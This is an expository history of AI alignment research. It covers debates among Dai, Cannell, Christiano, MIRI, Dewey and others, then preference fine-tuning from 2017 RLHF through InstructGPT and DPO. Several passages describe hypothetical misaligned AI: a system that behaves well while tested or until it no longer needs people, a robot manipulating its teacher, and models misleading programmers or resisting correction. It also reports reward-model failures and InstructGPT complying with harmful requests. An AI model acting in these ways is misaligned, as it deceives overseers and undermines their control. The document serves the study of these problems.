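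Dai thought that learning values raised problems that driving does not. A machine that was overconfident and wrong about people's values even once might do irreparable damage. It would think much faster than the people it learned from, so stopping to ask them questions would slow it down, and developers willing to let it ask less would have an advantage. Dai also didn't know what his own values were for the strange situations that advanced technology might create. He wanted a machine to work them out as he would, by doing philosophy, and he wasn't sure that gradual improvements in value learning would ever produce one that could.

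They also disagreed about testing. Dai pointed out that a machine with the wrong values might realise it was being tested and behave well until its release. Cannell answered that this would require several things to go wrong together and the operators to miss all of them. He proposed raising human-level machines in a simulated world with medieval knowledge, where they wouldn't know they were in a simulation. Designs that behaved well would move gradually into simulations closer to the modern world.

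Dai and Cannell were closer to agreement than these exchanges suggest. Dai thought MIRI's approach was probably the safest but might be too slow to make any difference, and he wanted people to try others. He called "safer than humans" a low bar, but conceded that Cannell's plan might be the best anyone could realistically hope for. Cannell thought MIRI was worth funding as a long shot. He said that progress in machine learning comes mostly from experiments, but admitted that nobody can test the future situations that most need testing. He did not know what series of experiments would lead to a safe superintelligence.

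### A disagreement that some algebra helped to settle

Cannell was also arguing with Christiano about the easy goal inference problem, which Cannell thought fairly tractable. With unlimited data and computing power, he expected a few hundred lines of code to be enough to extract a person's goals. He proposed fitting a standard model of a reward-seeking agent to everything the person does:

policy(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s, a)

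Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′

V(s) = the highest Q(s, a) available in s

Here p is what the person expects to follow from each action, R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Once the data had determined all three, designers could give R to a machine with a much better p.

Christiano replied that the inferred reward, R, need not represent what the person wants. Suppose a video-game player wants a high score but always misses fast balls in the left-hand corner. A model that assumes she wants points and plays perfectly will fail to predict those misses. One of the degenerate rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann later described assigns 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. It predicts all her actions, including the misses, so with enough data it will fit better than the first model, and a machine that maximises it will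 miss the same balls.

After writing out the equations, Cannell agreed that his model needed more structure. He suggested first training the model of the world on its own, limited to roughly the size of the human cortex, and then fitting the reward. Christiano expected this to become complicated. Cannell came to suspect that fully carrying out inverse reinforcement learning would require reverse-engineering the brain.

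Cannell had wondered whether he and Christiano had fundamentally different mindsets, since Cannell was an engineer who cared about results and Christiano seemed to care about how the model worked inside. But a few lines of algebra changed his mind about the model, so the difference can't have been much of an obstacle.

Christiano, although he was moving towards machine learning, also asked others to be more formal. Stuart Armstrong worried that a robot in an assistance game would manipulate the person it was learning from. Suppose it has to deliver a parcel to her home or her office, the office is further away, and it takes her wish to be whatever she says when asked. The robot then has a reason to make her say "home". Christiano told Armstrong to write down the model precisely before trying to fix it. In the usual model, her preference is settled before the robot acts, and her words are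 only evidence of it. The robot learns nothing from an answer it knows it forced, and it has no reason to try to influence her answer if it doesn't know it can.

Armstrong answered that a robot's model of humans could still be badly wrong. If someone says at gunpoint that she has never been happier, a robot that assumes people are perfectly rational will conclude that she enjoys being threatened. This misspecification problem would remain after Christiano had cleared up the manipulation problem.

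### What MIRI wanted to study

MIRI also worked on value learning. In the 2015 report *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares discussed machines that learn what to value from labelled examples. He warned that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. He also wanted the machine to notice when its examples were ambiguous and ask for clarification. For example, if everyone in the good examples is both happy and smiling, the machine can't tell from the labels which of the two matters.

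Taylor and co-authors (2016) looked at the same difficulty in machine-learning systems. They wanted to be able to ask a system to find a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". They observed that naive attempts to write this as a formal objective usually reward behaviour that nobody intended.

MIRI gave priority, however, to its theory of ideal agents, a programme it called highly reliable agent design. The programme had four main topics:

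- **Epistemology.** How should an agent learn about a world that physically contains it, and that may contain other agents simulating it?
- **Decision theory.** How should an agent choose when the world also contains copies of it, or others who can predict it?
- **Logical uncertainty.** What probability should an agent give to something that follows from what it already knows but would take too long to work out, such as who wins from a given chess position?
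- **Vingean reflection.** How can an agent reason reliably about a more powerful agent that it can't simulate?

None of these is a question about human preferences. People outside MIRI therefore found it hard to see why they should come first.

### A funder's assessment

One of those people was deciding how to spend money on it. Daniel Dewey led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had already funded MIRI while expressing strong reservations about its research. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, explained that he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for the programme. Most versions neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture MIRI's views, so he fell back on a simple one:

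1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how a system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers should therefore understand deeply what they are doing, starting with that description.

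Dewey agreed with much of this. He found the existing theories of ideal agents unsatisfying, mostly for MIRI's reasons, and thought people should be very worried about an advanced system if nobody could describe what it was doing in a way that made them confident in it. But he doubted that this programme would provide such a description.

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| The theory will apply to early advanced AI systems | About 25% |
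| Mature theory would significantly help to build aligned AI, if researchers did little other alignment work | About 20% |
| The same, if they did a reasonable amount of other alignment work | About 10% |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising | About 75% |

His main reason was that he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in that system. AIXI and its relatives were the closest existing work. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired them, but he thought this was much weaker than what MIRI was claiming. He added that successful attempts to use axioms this way on current systems would be most likely to raise his estimate.

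Dewey also gave weight to other researchers' views. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical research. Dewey knew that good work can go unrecognised, as few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant step forward in philosophy. But AI researchers, including some at CHAI, had taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, so he didn't think MIRI's unfamiliar style could explain their lack of interest in this one.

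The alternative he favoured drew heavily on Christiano. Designers would train a system directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed one by one. The system would also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them, and check with people.

Such a system would imitate human judgement imperfectly, which seems to leave it open to the third step of MIRI's case. Dewey quoted Christiano's answer, which was that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed. Christiano argued that the right interpretation of what people want is surrounded by a "massive crater" of interpretations that are good enough. He expected a machine with any of these to ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would eventually lead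 it to the right interpretation.

This argument works only if the machine keeps asking. The letter-recycling robot in the previous section could have known that its owner didn't want to be killed, but it no longer expected to learn anything from her objections. So the crater includes only those roughly correct goals held by a machine that keeps treating people's objections as informative. Christiano expected training to produce such machines fairly easily, but Yudkowsky did not. In a separate exchange, Christiano said he wanted a machine to learn from people's judgements that huge side effects are bad, whereas Yudkowsky thought designers should solve that problem themselves to be sure of the result.

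Dewey was also optimistic because he expected that if the lack of theory did leave dangerous gaps, some would cause failures in earlier systems, where researchers could notice them and turn back to theory. But he was fairly sure that some failures would appear only in very capable systems, and he worried that the early ones might come too late or be too hard to interpret.

He concluded that MIRI was about the right size. He thought a 10% chance of being useful justified some support, particularly since few other funders were interested. One reader thought that even at 10%, the right number of people to put on the problem was "as many as are available". The two could have disagreed about what to fund even if they had agreed on every credence in the table.

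### MIRI's replies

Soares called Dewey's four steps a decent summary but changed the third, that any minor mistake is likely to cause a catastrophe. He thought instead that designers could make many small-looking mistakes early on that would make the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared these to a decision in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Decades later, this was still a major source of security holes.

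Soares also said that he expected any large piece of software to have plenty of trivial flaws, and that advanced AI need not be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. He thought even a serious flaw would most likely only stop the system from working, or might misalign it so obviously that its developers would see they mustn't deploy it. If a safety-conscious team asked MIRI how its project would probably fail, Soares would answer that the team might be unable to build advanced AI at all, or might easily tell that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix this in any reasonable time.

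In this reply, the disagreement is about how long repairs would take. In the second of Soares's outcomes, the team sees the failure clearly but does not understand the system well enough to repair it, because getting a system to direct its thinking at the right problem is "particularly difficult to hack together from scratch late in development". Dewey was counting on researchers to learn from early failures and then fill the gap in their understanding, but Soares thought they might not have time. MIRI also worried about hidden failures, which critics often took to be the basis of its case.

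The reply is consistent with what MIRI had written two years before, which set a demanding standard but didn't require proof. MIRI had said that designers of a superintelligent agent would want unusually high confidence in its safety before testing it online, and that "trial and error alone won't cut it".

Soares also gave less weight than Dewey to unforeseen problems. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty, for instance, because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with it, and people who understand that reasoning are better able to direct it toward the intended goal. He was not thinking of any single disaster that this work would prevent. He preferred Shannon, Turing and Bayes to AIXI as examples of useful basic theory. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using.

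Dewey was puzzled, since Soares had just said that MIRI often focused on failures that are easy to foresee. A further reply from MIRI listed some. A system might push towards extreme solutions that satisfy its instructions in unwanted ways. It might optimise something that matches the intended goal only while the system is weak. Or it might have a reason to mislead its programmers. MIRI expected better theory to help with all of these at once, and did not match each research topic to a particular failure. This is a reasonable way to defend basic science, but it makes the programme hard to evaluate because no single result would show that it was failing.

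Another commenter suggested a simpler explanation for the disagreement. Learning from people might reduce the risk of catastrophe quickly and substantially, but someone who wanted the risk at or near zero, or wanted AI to create an optimal world, might still insist on mathematics. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that neither aim had influenced MIRI's choice of research or its doubts about learning from people. Dewey agreed that everyone would fall well short of proof. He thought both sides were looking for some mix of a basic explanation of why a design should be aligned and evidence that the real system fits that explanation.

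Bensinger pointed instead to a passage by Christiano, who gave his own approach roughly even odds of being workable and thought MIRI considered it obviously unworkable. Christiano believed researchers should try the easy approaches thoroughly before rallying behind "a crazy hard approach", while MIRI thought it had more or less ruled the easy ones out. Bensinger accepted this with the correction that they also disagreed about which approaches look easy. Soares thought the alternatives to MIRI's approach looked harder. Christiano's plan, in which each aligned system would help train a more capable successor, would strike an ordinary game theorist as much stranger than a theory built around goals and utilities.

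### Whether the newer idea had an unfair advantage

Dai raised a different objection to Dewey's 75%. Christiano's approach might look better only because it was less mature, having received at most a tenth as much public discussion as MIRI's. Each critic might have thought of a different problem and decided it wasn't so bad, without knowing how many others there were. Dai also noticed that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on the MIRI grant (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah) either came from machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Two of them worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

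Christiano, who was already writing code, answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete. He also thought that many of his problems would turn up in MIRI's programme sooner or later, and argued that, if so, people should concentrate on the difficulties both approaches share. For example, an ideal reasoner that considers every possible program can, like a neural network, settle on one that predicts well for years and then fails disastrously. Steinhardt was critical of deep learning but supported the OpenAI grant. He pointed out that Christiano, who knew MIRI's work better than almost anyone outside it, had started out on MIRI's approach before shifting towards machine learning.

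Kaj Sotala suggested a more modest role for the theory. Programs in which several processes change the same data at once are hard to get right, because the processes may overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Computer scientists developed temporal logic, which can state a requirement such as "a process that requests this file will eventually get it" and help check whether a design meets it. Temporal logic isn't meant to describe the whole program, and Sotala thought MIRI's theory might likewise give designers precise requirements for one part of an AI system. On that view, designers would use theory and trial together, and Dewey's objection to complete axioms would be much weaker.

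### Whether an ideal agent is the right test

In 2019, two years after Dewey's assessment, the same issue came up over inverse reinforcement learning itself. Michael Cohen, who worked on the theory of ideal agents, published a short proposal for using the method in general environments. Standard algorithms assume a limited number of possible states and a ready-made record of what the person did. A household robot has only a camera feed, and it has to work out which changes in the picture are the householder's actions before it can infer anything from them. Cohen said people usually described inverse reinforcement learning as though it were nearly complete, and he wanted fully specified proposals that others could test against an ideal agent.

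Shah, then at CHAI, took this as a dig at the centre. He had written a series of posts partly to explain that nobody there planned to run the algorithm and read off "the one true utility function". He also rejected the test, writing that the systems people actually build "are not going to look anything like that".

Cohen defended the test in three steps:

1. An agent is competent to the extent that its model of the world is close to the truth, or at least about as close as a typical person's.
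2. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, whose possibilities include the truth, also ends up with a model close to the truth. A competent agent's model must therefore be close to the ideal one.
3. If an idea is unsafe when an ideal reasoner carries it out, a real agent built on the same idea will either be incompetent or behave much the same way, and so be unsafe by default.

Cohen added that flaws are much easier to spot in the ideal version. Suppose an ideal reasoner would conclude from years of video that the householder likes having dirt under the rug. Cohen argued that a robot that used less computation but understood the house equally well would tend to make the same mistake, but engineers might not find out until it lifted the rug to put dirt there.

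When Cohen asked which step seemed wrong, Shah said that dividing an agent into goals, a model of the world and planning was the wrong way to think about agents. He saw no obvious mistake in Cohen's reasoning if one accepted that division.

The argument has a gap even for someone who does. Its first two steps concern predictions, and Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that two learners can make identical predictions while inferring opposite goals. A competent approximation should therefore share any flaw that comes from what the ideal agent believes will happen, but it might not share flaws in how the agent infers what people want, which are the kind value learning is mostly about. Still, a designer who can't make an idea safe with unlimited computing power has at least some reason to doubt that approximating it with less will make it safe.

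### How the participants explained the disagreement

Several of these people tried to explain why they kept disagreeing, and a common answer was taste. Chan and Dewey both gave this answer without explaining where the taste came from. Chan used it to explain the exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, and Dewey thought his advisers' low opinion of MIRI's theory came mostly from their technical knowledge and "research taste".

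Shah preferred to talk about empirical beliefs. During the 2019 discussion, another participant quoted an article in which Russell described a formal problem for machines and said that a machine that solved it would be guaranteed to be beneficial. The participant asked whether this was the plan Shah was disowning. Shah agreed that it sounded like that plan but didn't believe it was Russell's. He suspected that Russell's beliefs about the world were so different from his own that they were in effect working on a "different problem", and he said the same of himself and MIRI. He added that most of CHAI's graduate students had somewhat different opinions about what makes AI dangerous.

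Ordinary academic pressures kept these differences hidden. Shah thought Russell hadn't answered the forum's objections because he was very busy and had many other people to persuade. Another participant observed that CHAI's students improved their chances of a professorship by publishing papers and gained little by writing down their overall strategy.

The disagreement over method depended partly on how suddenly people expected powerful AI to arrive. Replying to Dewey, a reader named Tobias argued that a sudden jump would favour MIRI's theory-first approach, since designers would have one chance to get the fundamentals right, while gradual progress would bring warnings and time to try different safety methods. Someone objected that even during a slow transition, a misaligned system might behave well until it no longer needed people's cooperation. Sotala replied that if many such systems were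 competing, one with poor prospects might do better by acting early, which would reveal its misalignment.

Around 2021, a critic, apparently Cannell again, said that MIRI had bet heavily against neural networks and lost. A MIRI respondent, apparently Bensinger, agreed that Yudkowsky had expected other methods to reach milestones such as mastering Go. The respondent also agreed that MIRI had looked for approaches that would be easier to align, without expecting to succeed, because it didn't think anyone could align deep learning. But the respondent denied that MIRI had been wrong about the difficulty, since it was as pessimistic as ever about aligning neural networks. On this evidence, MIRI's forecast about which methods would work can be judged a failure, but it remained an open question whether MIRI was right about which would be safe.

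In 2018, Richard Ngo offered a more philosophical explanation, which he called "realism about rationality". Some people expect intelligence to have a simple and powerful theory, and see rationality as similar to momentum in physics, which a short equation captures exactly. Others think it is more like an organism's fitness in biology, a useful idea that remains messy in any particular case. Searching for the laws of ideal reasoning makes sense if the first group is right, but if the second is, the search will probably produce elegant mathematics that doesn't describe any system people build.

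Abram Demski, a MIRI theorist, was among those who objected to this framing, which fits MIRI rather loosely. In 2020, Issa Rice reviewed the debate and separated three things such a theory might do. It could make people less confused about agents, which would help them predict and fix problems. It could let them build an agent they understood from the ground up. Or it could predict how arbitrary agents would behave. Rice concluded that people at MIRI relied mainly on the first two. The first doesn't need exact equations, so someone could accept that rationality is as messy as fitness and still want to do the work. Shah, one of the main critics, thought a precise theory unlikely. He accepted that an imprecise one might help people understand reasoning, but doubted that they could learn much of importance from it about the systems companies were building.

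Most of these explanations depend on predictions about what advanced AI will be like, how fast it will arrive and how hard it will be to repair. People with the same taste in research could disagree about all three. But taste may have influenced which predictions people found plausible, since none could yet be checked.

### Planners, learned programs and the worst case

Shah's prediction about how advanced AI would be built mattered more to his choice of research than his opinion about method. By 2022, he considered assistance games a great framework and was unworried by several of the usual objections to them. He didn't work on them because he expected advanced AI to come from scaling up deep learning. If explicit planning or search had seemed likely to produce it, he would have been excited to develop assistance games further. Russell had programs of that kind in mind when he defended assistance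 games in his exchange with Yudkowsky.

The difference is where the designer can put the uncertainty about goals. In an explicit planner, a programmer writes down a set of possible goals, gives each a probability and designs the search to take all of them into account. Deep learning is itself a search through a vast number of possible programs for one that does well in training, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. To have the safety properties of an assistance game, that program would have to keep track of what people might want and narrow it down by watching them. But training constrains only the program's behavior on the training examples. Many programs behave identically on those examples, and only some of them reason this way. Shah observed that researchers who try to pick out the right ones end up reinventing many of the field's other lines of research.

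Christiano's next step is even harder to explain as part of a dispute between theorists and builders. He had spent several years at OpenAI helping to develop preference fine-tuning, and in 2021, after leaving the company, he described a new way of working in *My research methodology*. Most ideas for keeping a neural network from deceiving its operators depend on facts about what such networks learn and how they change as they get larger. Christiano wanted a training method that would work whatever those facts turned out to be.

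Christiano would propose a training algorithm and then look for any plausible story in which it produced a system that deceived people and resisted correction. If he found one, he changed the algorithm and started again. This resembles the iterative approach, but with imagined failures in place of observed ones. He thought it could be faster than experiment, because one story is enough to reject an algorithm, while finding out how the algorithm behaves takes far longer. He could also use extremely simple cases, since the algorithm was supposed to work in those too.

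He still disagreed with MIRI about what to study. He wanted an algorithm that could compete with ordinary machine learning, and he didn't think he needed a theory of ideal reasoning to find it. He saw a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of failure, which he thought was high enough to gamble on. If the search failed, he expected it to at least reveal some simple situations in which serious misalignment seemed unavoidable.

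## Training on human comparisons, 2017–2022

Before Christiano began looking for hypothetical failures, he helped build a method for training on human evaluations that people could test on real systems, where they could observe its failures. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before then thought the approach was impractical because human evaluations cost too much. A system that learns a video game by trial and error may need thousands of hours of play, and paying people to score all of it would be too expensive.

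In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind got round this by training a second neural network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements and using its predictions for most of the scoring. They wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but can't demonstrate. Nobody can show a four-legged robot how to walk by example, but almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks better.

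### From comparisons to a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The system acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the system's recent behaviour. A person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. The program discards the pairs she can't compare.
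3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

As the reward model changes, the system behaves differently, which gives the person new kinds of clips to compare.

The third process needs a human model, and the team used the noisy-choice rule with β set to 1:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for each clip. If the reward model gives 2 to a clip of the household robot carrying dirt to the bin and 1 to a clip of it putting the dirt under the rug, the formula again predicts a 73% chance that the householder will prefer the bin clip.

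Training then penalizes the model for each comparison by an amount called the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the clip she chose. The loss is 0.31 if she chose the bin and 1.31 if she chose the rug. Reducing the total loss raises the scores of clips people choose and lowers the scores of clips they reject. If she prefers the bin in nine out of ten such pairs, the best-fitting difference between the scores is log 9, or about 2.2.

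Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so the team shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to keep their average at zero and their spread constant.

The formula implies that people almost never choose wrongly when one clip is far better, but people sometimes press the wrong button whatever is on the screen. The team therefore also assumed that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the prediction in the example from 73% to 71%, caps all predictions at 95%, and reduces how much one careless answer can distort a reward model that fits all the others. It corrects the human model only for mistakes that follow no pattern.

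### Backflips and video games

The first tests used tasks that already had a correct score. The team hid this score from the system and used it to check the results. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to ordinary training on the true score |
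| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but no completed first level in Qbert |
| A hopping robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A running robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

The last three tasks had no score, and members of the team gave the feedback themselves. Experiments on the other tasks took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little, but the method was clearly affordable.

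In some tasks, systems trained on human feedback did better than systems trained on the official score. Contractors comparing clips of a four-legged robot were told to prefer those in which it stood upright, and this taught the robot more than the small bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward. In the driving game, contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The game itself gives points only for passing one, which a system acting at random seldom does.

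The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and nobody was comparing the later ones. The team concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

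### Copied sentences and a reversed sign

Christiano wanted to move to language models at once, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a bigger team in 2018, which published the first results a year later. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. People chose the best of four continuations, and the reward model learned from their choices.

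A language model can produce an enormous range of text, and the reward model has seen human judgements on very little of it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore charged the model for moving away from its original behaviour. For a reply y, training maximised

r(y) − κ × log(π(y) / ρ(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to the reply, ρ(y) is the probability that the original model gave to it, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model would have written a certain reply one time in a thousand, and the trained model writes it one time in ten. The ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6, so with κ at 0.1 the reply loses 0.46 of its score. Averaged over replies, the logarithm is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence.

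The penalty keeps the text close to the kind that the reward model can score, and it preserves some variety. The team also relied on it to keep the text coherent in two of the tasks, where people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive. When they removed the penalty in a trial that used an automatic measure of cheerfulness, the model wrote phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

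With the penalty, 5,000 comparisons were enough for these two tasks, and people preferred the new continuations to the original model's more than 85% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. These figures worried the team, who found that the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

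Copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the trained model accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. But labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to a summary written by a person. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The reward model had learned the labellers' preference for copying, which was not what the researchers wanted.

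They missed this during training partly because comparisons went straight into the reward model as they arrived. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the model might already have learned from that person's answers. They also warned that asking the same labellers to grade the finished model shows only that it satisfies those labellers.

Another, simpler failure came from a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward. The error also reversed the sign of the penalty, which kept the text fluent. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could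 halt a run that was going wrong.

This error resembles the reversed sign in Carey's off-switch game, published two years earlier. Carey's faulty robot ignored its operator, but OpenAI's language model had no way to resist correction, so the team could fix the code and start again. The repair was easy because the model was weak and its failure was obvious once someone looked.

### Repairing the summaries

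Several of the same researchers returned to summaries the next year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). The team collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model between batches, which gave them time to check the labelling. They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In 2019, when labellers chose among four texts, they had agreed with researchers less than half the time.

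The new data set contained 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback had also taught the models to write longer summaries, which people tend to like. After allowing for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human ones about 65% of the time. This model also summarised news articles well, without training on any.

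This looks like a success for the iterative approach, since the team had identified a failure, explained it and largely removed it. But the improvement can't all be credited to better labelling, because the team had also changed other things, including the size of the models, the starting point and the choice of posts, which were ones on which copying works badly. The new method took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a great deal of the researchers', and training the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. The team also found that too much training against a reward model made the summaries worse.

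### InstructGPT

Language models like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learn to predict the next piece of text on a web page. Someone who typed a question might therefore get back a list of similar questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to whatever OpenAI's customers were asking for, from brainstorming to rewriting. They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and trained them in three steps:

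1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. A reward model learned to predict them.
3. The model from the first step answered 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to score well on the reward model. The team kept the penalty for moving away from the first step's model.

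The team could repeat the last two steps with new comparisons, but most of its comparisons came from models that had been through only the first step.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when the team gave GPT-3 some well-chosen examples to follow. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The main training runs for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

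Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed the earlier warning about using the same labellers for training and grading. They hired a second group, who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. A second group can help detect whether a model has learned the quirks of particular people, but not mistakes that most people would make.

Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the comparisons used to train it. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The team suspected this happened because few training prompts contained false assumptions. InstructGPT also hedged on simple questions, perhaps because the instructions told labellers to reward humility. It usually did what users asked even when this could cause harm, and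 when told to be rude, it was ruder than GPT-3. Training had put helpfulness first, although the final evaluation gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness.

Ouyang and colleagues claimed to have aligned their model to the preferences of a particular group for a particular purpose, not to human values in general. Their labellers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI and judged responses to requests from its customers.

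They also took a side in the argument about method, calling their approach "iterative" and valuing its "clear empirical feedback loop of what works and what does not". Earlier alignment research had been rather abstract, they wrote, citing work led by MIRI's Nate Soares as an example of its theoretical side. They conceded that improving current systems would not directly confront problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They presented the method as a way to learn about alignment and a component of later proposals, not as a finished solution.

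### Doing without the reward model

InstructGPT needed a reward model, a language model and an unstable reinforcement-learning stage to connect them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that some algebra can replace the first and last of these. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. With the penalty in place, the best possible model gives each reply a probability of

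π(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y) / κ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give two replies, the reward model scores them 2 and 1, and κ is ½. The best model then gives the first reply 88% of the time and the second 12%.

One can also run this backwards. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as κ × log(π(y) / ρ(y)), plus a term containing Z that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The comparison formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels:

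r(y₁) − r(y₂) = κ × log(π(y₁) / ρ(y₁)) − κ × log(π(y₂) / ρ(y₂))

In the example, the right-hand side is ½ × log(0.88 / 0.5) − ½ × log(0.12 / 0.5), which is 1, the difference between the original scores. DPO puts this expression into the comparison formula and adjusts the language model directly to fit people's choices. It doesn't need a separate reward model, because the difference between two answers' scores can be calculated from the probabilities that the language model and the original model give them.

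DPO also answers the question of identifiability. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't show whether every reply to that prompt deserves 10 extra points. Rafailov and colleagues proved that rewards differing only in this way lead to the same best model, so the ambiguity does no harm. Ng and Russell faced a much worse problem, because their observer couldn't even rule out a reward of zero for everything. The DPO proof still assumes that people choose according to the formula.

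In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the older procedure and much simpler. But DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and training on fixed sets had caused problems in Pong and had produced less accurate summaries in 2019. Developers can still collect new comparisons and train again.

Other researchers loosened the remaining assumptions. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists two of the resulting methods, IPO and KTO. IPO fits pairwise preferences without assuming that they reflect an underlying reward. KTO needs only judgements of whether individual replies are desirable, not comparisons between them.

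As of 2026, companies have changed much of the procedure used in the GPT-3 experiments. Contractors once supplied all the judgements, but language models following written criteria now supply many of them. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, which requires no model of human judgement. The comparison formula remains standard.

### What it kept from inverse reinforcement learning

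Lambert remarks that the literature on preference fine-tuning seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related. He thinks this is mainly because a stable method emerged through engineering. Both approaches infer a reward from human behaviour, using a model of that behaviour that their users know is wrong. For instance, Lambert points out that people's preferences shift as they label many examples in a row, while preference fine-tuning treats each answer as independent of the last.

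The formula also treats disagreement among labellers as if it were one person's uncertainty. Suppose seven labellers in ten always prefer a blunt answer and the other three always prefer a gentle one. The formula fits this with a reward difference of log(7/3), or about 0.85, just as it would for one person who mildly preferred bluntness. The reward model can't represent that three people in ten dislike the result every time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so such disagreement was not rare.

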